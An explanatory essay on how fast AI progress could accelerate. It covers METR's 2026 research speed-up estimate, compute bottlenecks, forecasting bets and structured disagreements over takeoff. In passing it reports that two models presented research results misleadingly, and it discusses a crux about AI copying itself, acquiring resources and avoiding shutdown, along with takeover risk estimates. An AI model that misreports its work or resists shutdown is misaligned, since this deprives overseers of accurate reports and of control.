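| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.96 times | 1.51 times |
| 35 times | 5.9 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |

An engineer who hands 80% of the coding to AI and becomes 32% faster would speed up overall progress by about 7%. A fourfold gain, as in Anthropic's March survey, would speed it up by 44%.

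The table leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips. When progress doubles, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but hiring does not speed up to match, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold the new pace. For this reason Cotra raises the estimate for Anthropic's researchers to about 10 times, meaning that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day. This is more than the output of a team of ten, since a team of ten does much less than ten times the work of one person. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

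The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 12 is another informal self-report. The 10 also depends heavily on the measurement it starts from. By the reasoning in the table, overall progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires researchers to be about 9 times as fast. If AI caused only 80% of that acceleration, they need to be about 7 times as fast. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, the figure METR gets when it includes every developer's models, they need to be only 3.6 times as fast, which is close to the answer in the March survey.

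### Why forecasters changed their estimates

Several forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier after METR's report, partly because the measured speed-up was larger than they had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That range is below the confidence interval of METR's main estimate, although it is close to the 1.4 figure for all developers.

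The report also included models that Anthropic had not released. The results for the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. With the internal models included, scores kept rising quickly after the jump, which makes that explanation much harder to defend. Including these models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic publication, to 1.9 times.

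AI companies have an interest in describing their technology as powerful, but METR's researchers had reached a similar conclusion after seeing the internal data. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result. He thought people should have believed the companies sooner, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation of the feedback loop leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

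In the growth models, the initial speed-up from automation is separate from r, which determines whether progress then keeps accelerating, so a doubling of the pace is not by itself an explosion. METR compared only two periods, and its figure of 1.9 would be much the same whether the pace had doubled once and then stayed constant or was still rising. Cotra's point that ideas become harder to find suggests a way to distinguish these cases. If AI stopped getting more useful to researchers, progress should gradually slow again. If the pace keeps rising without faster growth in compute or staff, AI's contribution must be growing quickly.

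### The case for doubt

Naam, who asked in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was, is the best-known sceptic in this part of the debate. Several of the results above support doubts about self-improvement. The leading models could not reinvent SDPO, authors rejected both open-ended research projects, and progress across all developers has sped up by only 1.4 times. The largest gains come from tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how far its benchmark results apply to other work. Naam had found a similar contrast between general test scores and the length of task that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google.

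*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the shadow evaluations, makes a related criticism of the benchmarks. They test research tasks where success is easy to verify, which are only a narrow part of what researchers do. AI agents' improvement at these tasks has led people to speculate that self-improvement is close.

Anthropic considers a version of this objection, that choosing the right problem matters most and people still do it. It answers that breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says Claude is good at this work and that, even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each person could direct far more work than before. Anthropic also thinks research judgement may turn out to be an ordinary skill that AI lacks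 for a while and then acquires.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects no acceleration. It is a weaker argument for an explosion, because the people who set directions and check results have limited capacity. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than people can read it. Both models in InnovationEval also presented results in a misleading way, and having to catch this adds to the work of review.

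Anthropic's reply also depends on compute. It argues that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly, and that running one now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. If so, researchers who are ten times as fast will soon be waiting for chips. The sceptics have a strong case that AI cannot yet do research alone, but a weaker one if they deny that it speeds up human researchers. Neither side's evidence shows whether the speed-up can continue on a fixed stock of chips.

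### Restricting compute on purpose

In their essay on the software intelligence explosion, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress if there were a million AI systems, each better than the best human AI researcher. Their proposal to assign compute budgets at random would help answer this by separating the effect of chips from that of researchers.

The most useful version would also vary the researchers' speed. Half of the participants could get a better AI model, as in METR's pilot, and half of each group could get only a tenth of the usual compute. If compute and researchers can replace each other, the better model should help at least as much when compute is scarce. If they cannot, it should hardly help the participants with little compute, because they would be waiting for experiments. The table assumes that the better model doubles the researchers' speed and that compute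 and researchers start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Extra research with the usual compute | Extra research with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 73% |

The three results are too similar for a small trial to distinguish at the usual level of compute, but they differ greatly with a tenth of it. Even a precise experiment therefore provides little evidence about a compute bottleneck if it only measures how much AI helps researchers under present conditions.

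Neither METR nor Epoch AI has done this in the experiments described above. METR's pilot assigned AI models at random but did not vary compute, and Epoch AI gave both of its models the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Their methods would be easy to adapt. Epoch AI could give the same model 300, 3,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours and measure how much of SDPO's gain it achieves with each. The largest budget would be expensive, and the test would need more than one technique.

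Ho and Whitfill also proposed testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, and there is more evidence on this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested several known innovations, but only on small models, and extrapolated from those results. The solution Anthropic's agents found to the supervision problem did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. If that is typical, automated researchers will need large experiments to find out which of their ideas work.

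A compute trial would also have to last long enough for people to adapt. A team used to plentiful chips would do badly in its first week with a tenth as many, but might do much better after a few months of designing smaller experiments, so short trials would make the bottleneck look worse than it is. To run a longer trial, companies would have to give up months of their researchers' work, and the results would be the sort of information that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

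## Bets, forecasts and structured disagreements

Until a company runs such a trial, people who disagree about takeoff have to argue from evidence that fits several views. Some have made bets or published forecasts. Others have held structured discussions in which each side says in advance what would change its mind.

### Why honest people can keep disagreeing

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start with the same probabilities cannot agree to disagree. Suppose two such people revise their probabilities correctly as they learn more. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal. This holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

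Suppose Ana and Ben both start by giving a fast takeoff a 50% chance. Ana sees evidence that is three times as likely if takeoff is fast than if it is slow, and announces 75%. Ben sees other evidence that is twice as likely if takeoff is slow, and announces 33%. Each knows that the other began at 50%, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they combine to odds of 3:2 in favor of a fast takeoff, and both now say 60%. But if Ana had started at 75% and seen no evidence, Ben would learn nothing about takeoff from her announcement and would stay at 33%.

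Cotra, Kokotajlo, Erdil and others debated AI timelines in writing for three hours in 2023. They disagreed partly about what kind of reasoning to trust. Erdil said he generally distrusts arguments for wild conclusions, such as humanity using 1,000 times more energy within 10 or 20 years. Kokotajlo considered this distrust a poor guide to the truth compared with building models and debating them. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model like Davidson's would turn out to include most of what matters. He said that if he fully believed such a model, he would roughly agree with Cotra.

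The theorem's other conditions are not met either. Forecasts about takeoff are mostly rough guesses, and Erdil described his own median as the betting odds he would accept on intuition. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI company employee's confidence comes from secret data, temperament or a financial interest. Lack of conversation is probably a smaller problem, because the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that ideal reasoners can get close to agreement by exchanging fairly few messages, however much each of them knows.

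### Cruxes and likelihood ratios

Sharing conclusions is not enough to resolve a disagreement, so people look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. The most useful cruxes will be answered soon, and their answers would bring the two sides closer together.

Suppose Ana gives a fast takeoff a 60% chance and Ben gives it 20%. They ask whether AI will run a whole research project without help by the end of next year. If it does, Ana will go to 70% and Ben to 60%. If it doesn't, Ana will drop to 30% and Ben to 10%. Either answer would cut the gap from 40 percentage points to 20 or less. For these numbers to be consistent, Ana must think AI has a 75% chance of doing this by the deadline and Ben must think it has a 20% chance, so they also disagree about the crux.

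The likelihood ratio, an observation's probability on one view divided by its probability on the other, determines how far the observation should move anyone's opinion:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An observation that both views predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change their relative odds, however impressive it is. A new benchmark record therefore rarely settles a disagreement between people who all expected it.

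### The olympiad bet

The best-known test of this kind is a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be technically capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 had to be able to win gold at it within the contest's time limits. The two men staked credibility rather than money.

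Yudkowsky and Christiano chose mathematics for their bet because they had found nothing better. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over a four-year period at some point before the world ends, and $10 trillion being spent on training a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the end of the world was already near. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that events would settle in time.

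In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's olympiad. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions with no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems, as did a Google DeepMind system.

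Yudkowsky and Christiano worded the bet slightly differently, with Yudkowsky referring to the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped the stricter version, which required an AI built before the contest, would decide both the bet and the market. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

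The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08, or 2. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2:1. Someone who had favoured Christiano by 9:1 should still favour him by 9:2, giving Yudkowsky's view an 18% chance. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he also expected AI to fail, so he cannot claim much credit for predicting its success.

To turn odds of 1:9 into 9:1, the likelihood ratios must multiply to 81. If each result has a ratio of 2, the number needed, n, satisfies

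2ⁿ = 81, so n = log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3

Six such results, if independent, would raise the probability of Yudkowsky's view to 88%, and a seventh would raise it to 93%. Another olympiad gold a year later would add almost nothing, because everyone expected it by then.

Reaching 9:1 would take far more than seven bets, because most bets like this one end in a no even if Yudkowsky is right. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. With a true probability of 16%, each bet moves the odds towards Yudkowsky by an average of

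0.16 × log₂ 2 − 0.84 × log₂ (0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.05 doublings

At that rate, 6.3 doublings take about 127 bets. Sharper disagreement would greatly reduce that number. If one side said 80% and the other 20%, each bet would provide 1.2 doublings on average, so five or six bets would be enough.

Even a ratio of 2 may be too high. Neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question, so the bet partly tested their quick guesses about a field in which neither worked. One commenter proposed a ratio of 1.05. With that ratio, it would take 90 results to produce the same change of opinion. Christiano largely accepted the criticism. He had also warned that the outcome would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate.

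Yet he did say in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. These changes would multiply the odds by about 2.3 and 2, respectively.

Christiano's other forecast did well. He had given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads, and had written down a rule for choosing that problem. In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, but the hardest problem under the rule was problem 3, which they did not solve. In 2025, it was problem 6, which neither company solved. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this question, so the result can't show which of them forecast it better.

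In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions) made forecasts about the same gold medal. An online market on the bet had opened a few months earlier and stood at 40% after some early trading.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Likelihood ratio against Christiano |
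|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in FRI's tournament | 2.3% | 0.3 |
| Christiano | 8% | 1 |
| Specialists in FRI's tournament | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2 |
| Online market, early 2022 | 40% | 5 |

The anonymous traders therefore earned more credit than either man. They shared no theory of takeoff, so a good forecast about olympiad medals is only weak evidence for the forecaster's world view.

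### A forecast remembered wrongly

Bets also leave a record, so nobody has to rely on memory. In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He cited this as an example of good forecasters being surprised by AI, and said he had agreed with them at the time. A reader then looked up the forecasts and found that, on the day before the first game, AlphaGo's chance was about 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, another forecasting site.

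The difference changes whose forecast looks better after AlphaGo's victory. A rival who said 60% would have gained a ratio of 3 against forecasters who said 20%, but would have lost slightly against forecasters who said 65%. Yudkowsky might have had some other group in mind, but nobody in the discussion found one.

In 2014 Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo did it in two years. Most people learned of this unexpected jump in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, and forecasters had adjusted their forecasts by March. The case is evidence that AI can leap ahead of a trend, but it is poor evidence that forecasters fail to notice once the leap has begun.

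### The conversation of 2013

Some structured disagreements have aimed to produce a clear list of differences rather than a winner. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, met three critics of MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher and now chief executive of Anthropic. MIRI published a 62-page transcript with a summary of 12 disagreements.

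Steinhardt drafted the summary, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views badly and wrote his own versions. They printed each side's statement in its own words instead of looking for a shared wording. They dropped a couple of points whose phrasing they could not agree on, and published the list once every participant was satisfied.

Several entries concern takeoff. Steinhardt expected that AI below human level would not hugely affect the development of later AI, while Yudkowsky thought that building a very powerful AI would involve the AI optimising itself. Karnofsky wanted to leave many safety problems until better AI tools could help with them, but Yudkowsky replied that development might be going too fast by then. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a system that simply answers questions was fairly plausible, while Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard to build.

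Later events gave each side some support. Companies built capable question-answering systems well before anything like superintelligence, as Steinhardt and Amodei had thought possible. But AI that cannot yet replace researchers already speeds up AI development considerably, which fits badly with Steinhardt's other claim. Nobody attached a probability or a date to any entry, so we can't calculate how much credit either side deserves.

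Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* also includes a disagreement that was partly about the meaning of "reflective". Steinhardt called human brains extremely reflective, while Yudkowsky called them slightly reflective, about 2 on a scale from a bacterium at 0 to a superintelligent machine at 10. Steinhardt then said that he would accept a 2 for self-modification, and that by "reflective" he had meant something closer to robust. After clarifying this, the two still disagreed about how much that robustness mattered for AI.

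### Eight weeks of organised argument

FRI made a much more thorough attempt in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to discover why they disagree. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which depends partly on how fast takeoff is. FRI recruited 11 people who were concerned about this and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, held video calls and proposed cruxes. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

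At the end, the concerned group put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Their odds differed by a factor of about 200, so it would take nearly eight results as strong as the olympiad bet, all pointing the same way, to bring one group to the other's position.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But FRI expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point.

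The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon such effects could happen. The sceptics, like defenders of a slow takeoff, expected change to be slow enough for people to respond.

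The poor result may be due partly to FRI having picked people for their strong disagreement, since someone who has held an extreme view for years is unlikely to give it up in eight weeks. Surveys include less committed people but tend to be vaguer. In 2022, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers what would happen after machines reached human level. The median answer was a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within 30 years. That answer is compatible with a fast takeoff, a slow one or none at all.

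Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, without bringing the speakers together. They used several language models to break the speakers' arguments into different kinds of premises, and compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, rather than in their values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

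Evidence could in principle settle disagreements of this kind, but people can hardly test claims they haven't noticed making. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the podcasts depended on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left roughly a third of their causal claims unstated. The language models inferred these premises, so some may not match what the speakers believed.

### Putting numbers on a scenario

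In their 2023 dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil tried to make their assumptions explicit. They began by estimating when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do entirely remotely at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil also gave a 20% chance that it would take more than 175 years.

Kokotajlo then made up a scenario that ended in superintelligence in late 2026. For each stage, he asked the others how likely they would consider general AI by 2027 if events had reached that point.

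| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A model better than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| A version trained as an agent becomes widely popular | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A larger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
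| AI does almost all AI research by itself | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The odds suggest that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would draw fairly similar lessons from the same events, although the percentages seem to show Erdil resisting the evidence until the last moment. By the time AI has become a co-worker, Kokotajlo's odds would have risen 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's nearly 7-fold. Erdil's odds would still be far lower because they started far lower. Kokotajlo's were 16 times as high as Erdil's at the beginning and would be 21 times as high at that stage.

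The crux is in the last row, where Erdil's odds jump 44-fold, but even this crux depended on a definition that the participants had not settled. When Cotra asked Erdil what he took the sentence to mean, he said he had imagined AI running an entire laboratory. If AI did the research but could not take over the laboratory's other work, his odds might move only slightly or not at all.

Another possible crux was transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a very different setting. Erdil expected AI to remain bad at this for years, and said he would move towards Cotra's dates if AI improved greatly at it. Cotra also expected poor transfer, but thought developers could work around it by training AI directly on machine-learning research. Kokotajlo's forecast did not depend on transfer. If AI learned one type of video game and then quickly picked up another, all three would expect advanced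 AI sooner.

Greenblatt and Cotra reviewed the dialogue in early 2025. Greenblatt thought Kokotajlo's forecasts for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive, but that progress was much faster than in the future Erdil had described as typical. In that future, an AI company might earn about $30 billion a year after a decade, while revenue trends suggested it would take about three years. Cotra had expected tests of agents on tasks lasting up to a few hours to become too easy in two or three years, and it seemed likely to happen in half that time. But Cotra had also expected a useful assistant for booking flights and restaurants to arrive before AI could do hour-long programming tasks, and that had not happened.

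### Testing a whole outlook

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan (2025) looked for observations that would distinguish their views. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI must learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations. Because this takes time and mistakes can be expensive, he expects the effects of AI to spread over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra worries that companies will use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so most of the effects on everyone else would come late and all at once.

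Cotra asked whether Narayanan would change his mind if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be very convincing, because he expects costs to fall quickly. He also said he would revise his views substantially if records from inside AI companies showed AI systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money with little supervision.

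METR's 2026 study at Anthropic provided some of that inside view, but it measured the pace of model development rather than how much authority the company gave to AI. Cotra feared faster research, but Narayanan can accept that research is speeding up and still expect slow effects outside AI companies. Evidence of faster research therefore probably helps much less in deciding between their views than between the views of people who disagree about the research itself.

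Narayanan also criticised the usual approach to forecasting because questions with clear yes-or-no answers tend to be very narrow, as the olympiad bet was. He would rather have people describe competing world views, choose indicators for each, and judge which view fits better. This brings the test closer to what people care about, but the final judgement is open to the same biases as the original argument. Choosing the judges and indicators before the results are known would help.

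### Years of progress per year

Cotra's yardstick of February 2026 is such an indicator. It measures how much progress fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. The unit is one year of progress at the average pace of roughly the past 20 years.

For example, suppose the cost of a certain kind of battery used to fall by 15% a year, and then falls by 40% in a single year. The number of old years packed into the new one is

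ln(1 − 0.40) / ln(1 − 0.15) ≈ 3.1

On the fast view, AI improves itself far beyond human level within months, while physical technology barely changes. Within months, weeks or even days, it then produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving itself must also include factories and chips, so signs of it appear earlier in the physical world, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think AI will speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

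The number also affects how far a lead in AI puts a country ahead in military technology. A six-month lead in AI puts it about one year ahead if these fields make two years of progress a year, and a century ahead if they make 200.

Two people who both expect general AI in 2028 may expect values of 2 and 200 on Cotra's measure, a disagreement that their dates don't show. The measure's weakness is that it gives little warning, because on the fast view battery prices look normal until AI is already far beyond human ability. The result also depends on which metric one picks for each field, and fields such as spacecraft improve in irregular jumps.

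### Who changed their minds in late 2026

Christiano's position has changed considerably since the olympiad bet, when he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. He now gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year if nobody slows down. In Patel's interview of 16 November 2026, he also put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and described what had been a hypothetical danger as "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can.

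Christiano has changed his mind more about dates than about the shape of the curve. His slow takeoff always allowed for very rapid progress once AI did most of the research, and he now thinks that point is close. In practice, his view of what comes next has become much harder to distinguish from Yudkowsky's, because a smooth curve that reaches superintelligence in a year leaves people about as little time as a jump would.

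Patel (2026) also now expects superintelligence sooner, by 2030 and possibly in 2027, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it "at least the better part of a decade" away. Patel shortened the forecast partly because of METR's findings and OpenAI's report that daily AI use by the heaviest users among its researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer.

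The main reason was mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won olympiad gold, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that AI had made this progress without doing either. AI research may depend on such abilities even less than mathematics does, because companies mostly care whether a method works and have little use for theory that doesn't improve their models.

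One weakness of the comparison is that checking a proof takes little compute, while testing a training method takes a lot. When Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a training method, they did badly. Patel, a podcaster, also keeps some earlier doubts, having argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

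Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. His 2025 scenario *AI 2027* depicted a takeoff during 2027, and his group's dates then became later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI agents had improved faster than expected. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly earlier dates. At that time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. The group then moved its forecast to 2027, mainly because of METR's report.

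Lifland and colleagues calculated that the report implied AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulations that matched this figure, which moved the median date to February 2027. Also requiring a smaller speed-up in May, in line with the data, made the date later again. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

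The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several start from the same METR estimate or from Anthropic's own figures. The observation was also so unlikely under the model that it is a reason to trust the model less, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish what had gone wrong. Other measurements point to a slower pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised this figure to 75%.

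Mowshowitz complains that people should have believed the companies sooner, but he also fears that some have now overreacted. He gives automated AI researchers in 2027 somewhat less than a 50% chance. Forecasters' past revisions offer a simple test of the first complaint, because a forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Kokotajlo's group passes fairly well, having moved its dates both later and earlier. Someone whose dates have only ever moved closer should probably have moved them further the first time.

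Not everyone changed their view. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) wrote in October that AI will be superhuman at the engineering behind large-scale training within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. METR's report, published a month later, could fit this position because Lambert already expected faster engineering.

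### Did opinions converge?

Kokotajlo and Erdil are the best pair for checking this, because they made forecasts together in 2023 and again in November 2026.

| | 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's date | about 2027, for 99% of remote jobs | 2027, for superintelligence |
| Erdil's date | about 2065, for 99% of remote jobs | 2040, for full automation |
| Difference in years | nearly 40 | about 13 |
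| Erdil's remaining time compared with Kokotajlo's | about 10 times as long | about 13 times as long |

The comparison is only approximate because the definitions changed. Most of the gap in calendar years has closed because Erdil's forecast is now about 25 years earlier, while Kokotajlo's has hardly changed. But Kokotajlo now expects to wait about one year and Erdil about 13, so the ratio between their waits is as large as ever. That ratio may matter more to someone deciding what to do in 2027.

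Two people can update in the same direction and still end up further apart. If Kokotajlo gives the fast view a 50% chance and Erdil gives it 6%, and both see evidence that they consider four times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one, they should move to 80% and about 20%. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap has grown from 44 percentage points to 60. Their odds can only move closer together if they interpret some evidence differently or if one of them changes their general outlook.

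Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views show some signs of converging. In Patel's debate, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is close to 50%, their odds differ by a factor of 4 to 9, compared with 16 for general AI by 2027 in the earlier dialogue. Two or three results as strong as the olympiad bet would now bring Erdil to even odds. They have also pinpointed their disagreement, which is whether better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed data. Both think society needs a serious plan in either case, but Kokotajlo wants to slow the companies down now, while Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

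Erdil made two checkable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If either prediction fails, he will have been too optimistic about the near future. If both come true, that would do little to distinguish his view from Kokotajlo's, since Kokotajlo expects even more. The game result could still be informative if the AI quickly learned unfamiliar kinds of game, because Erdil named that kind of transfer in 2023 as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. Success after practice on thousands of similar games would not show such transfer.

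Kokotajlo's own prediction for 2027 is superintelligence, which is a far riskier forecast. But if Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion by 2029 is taken as 20% and Kokotajlo's as 50%, the absence of one by then will favour Erdil by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. If one has happened, the ratio will be 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour.
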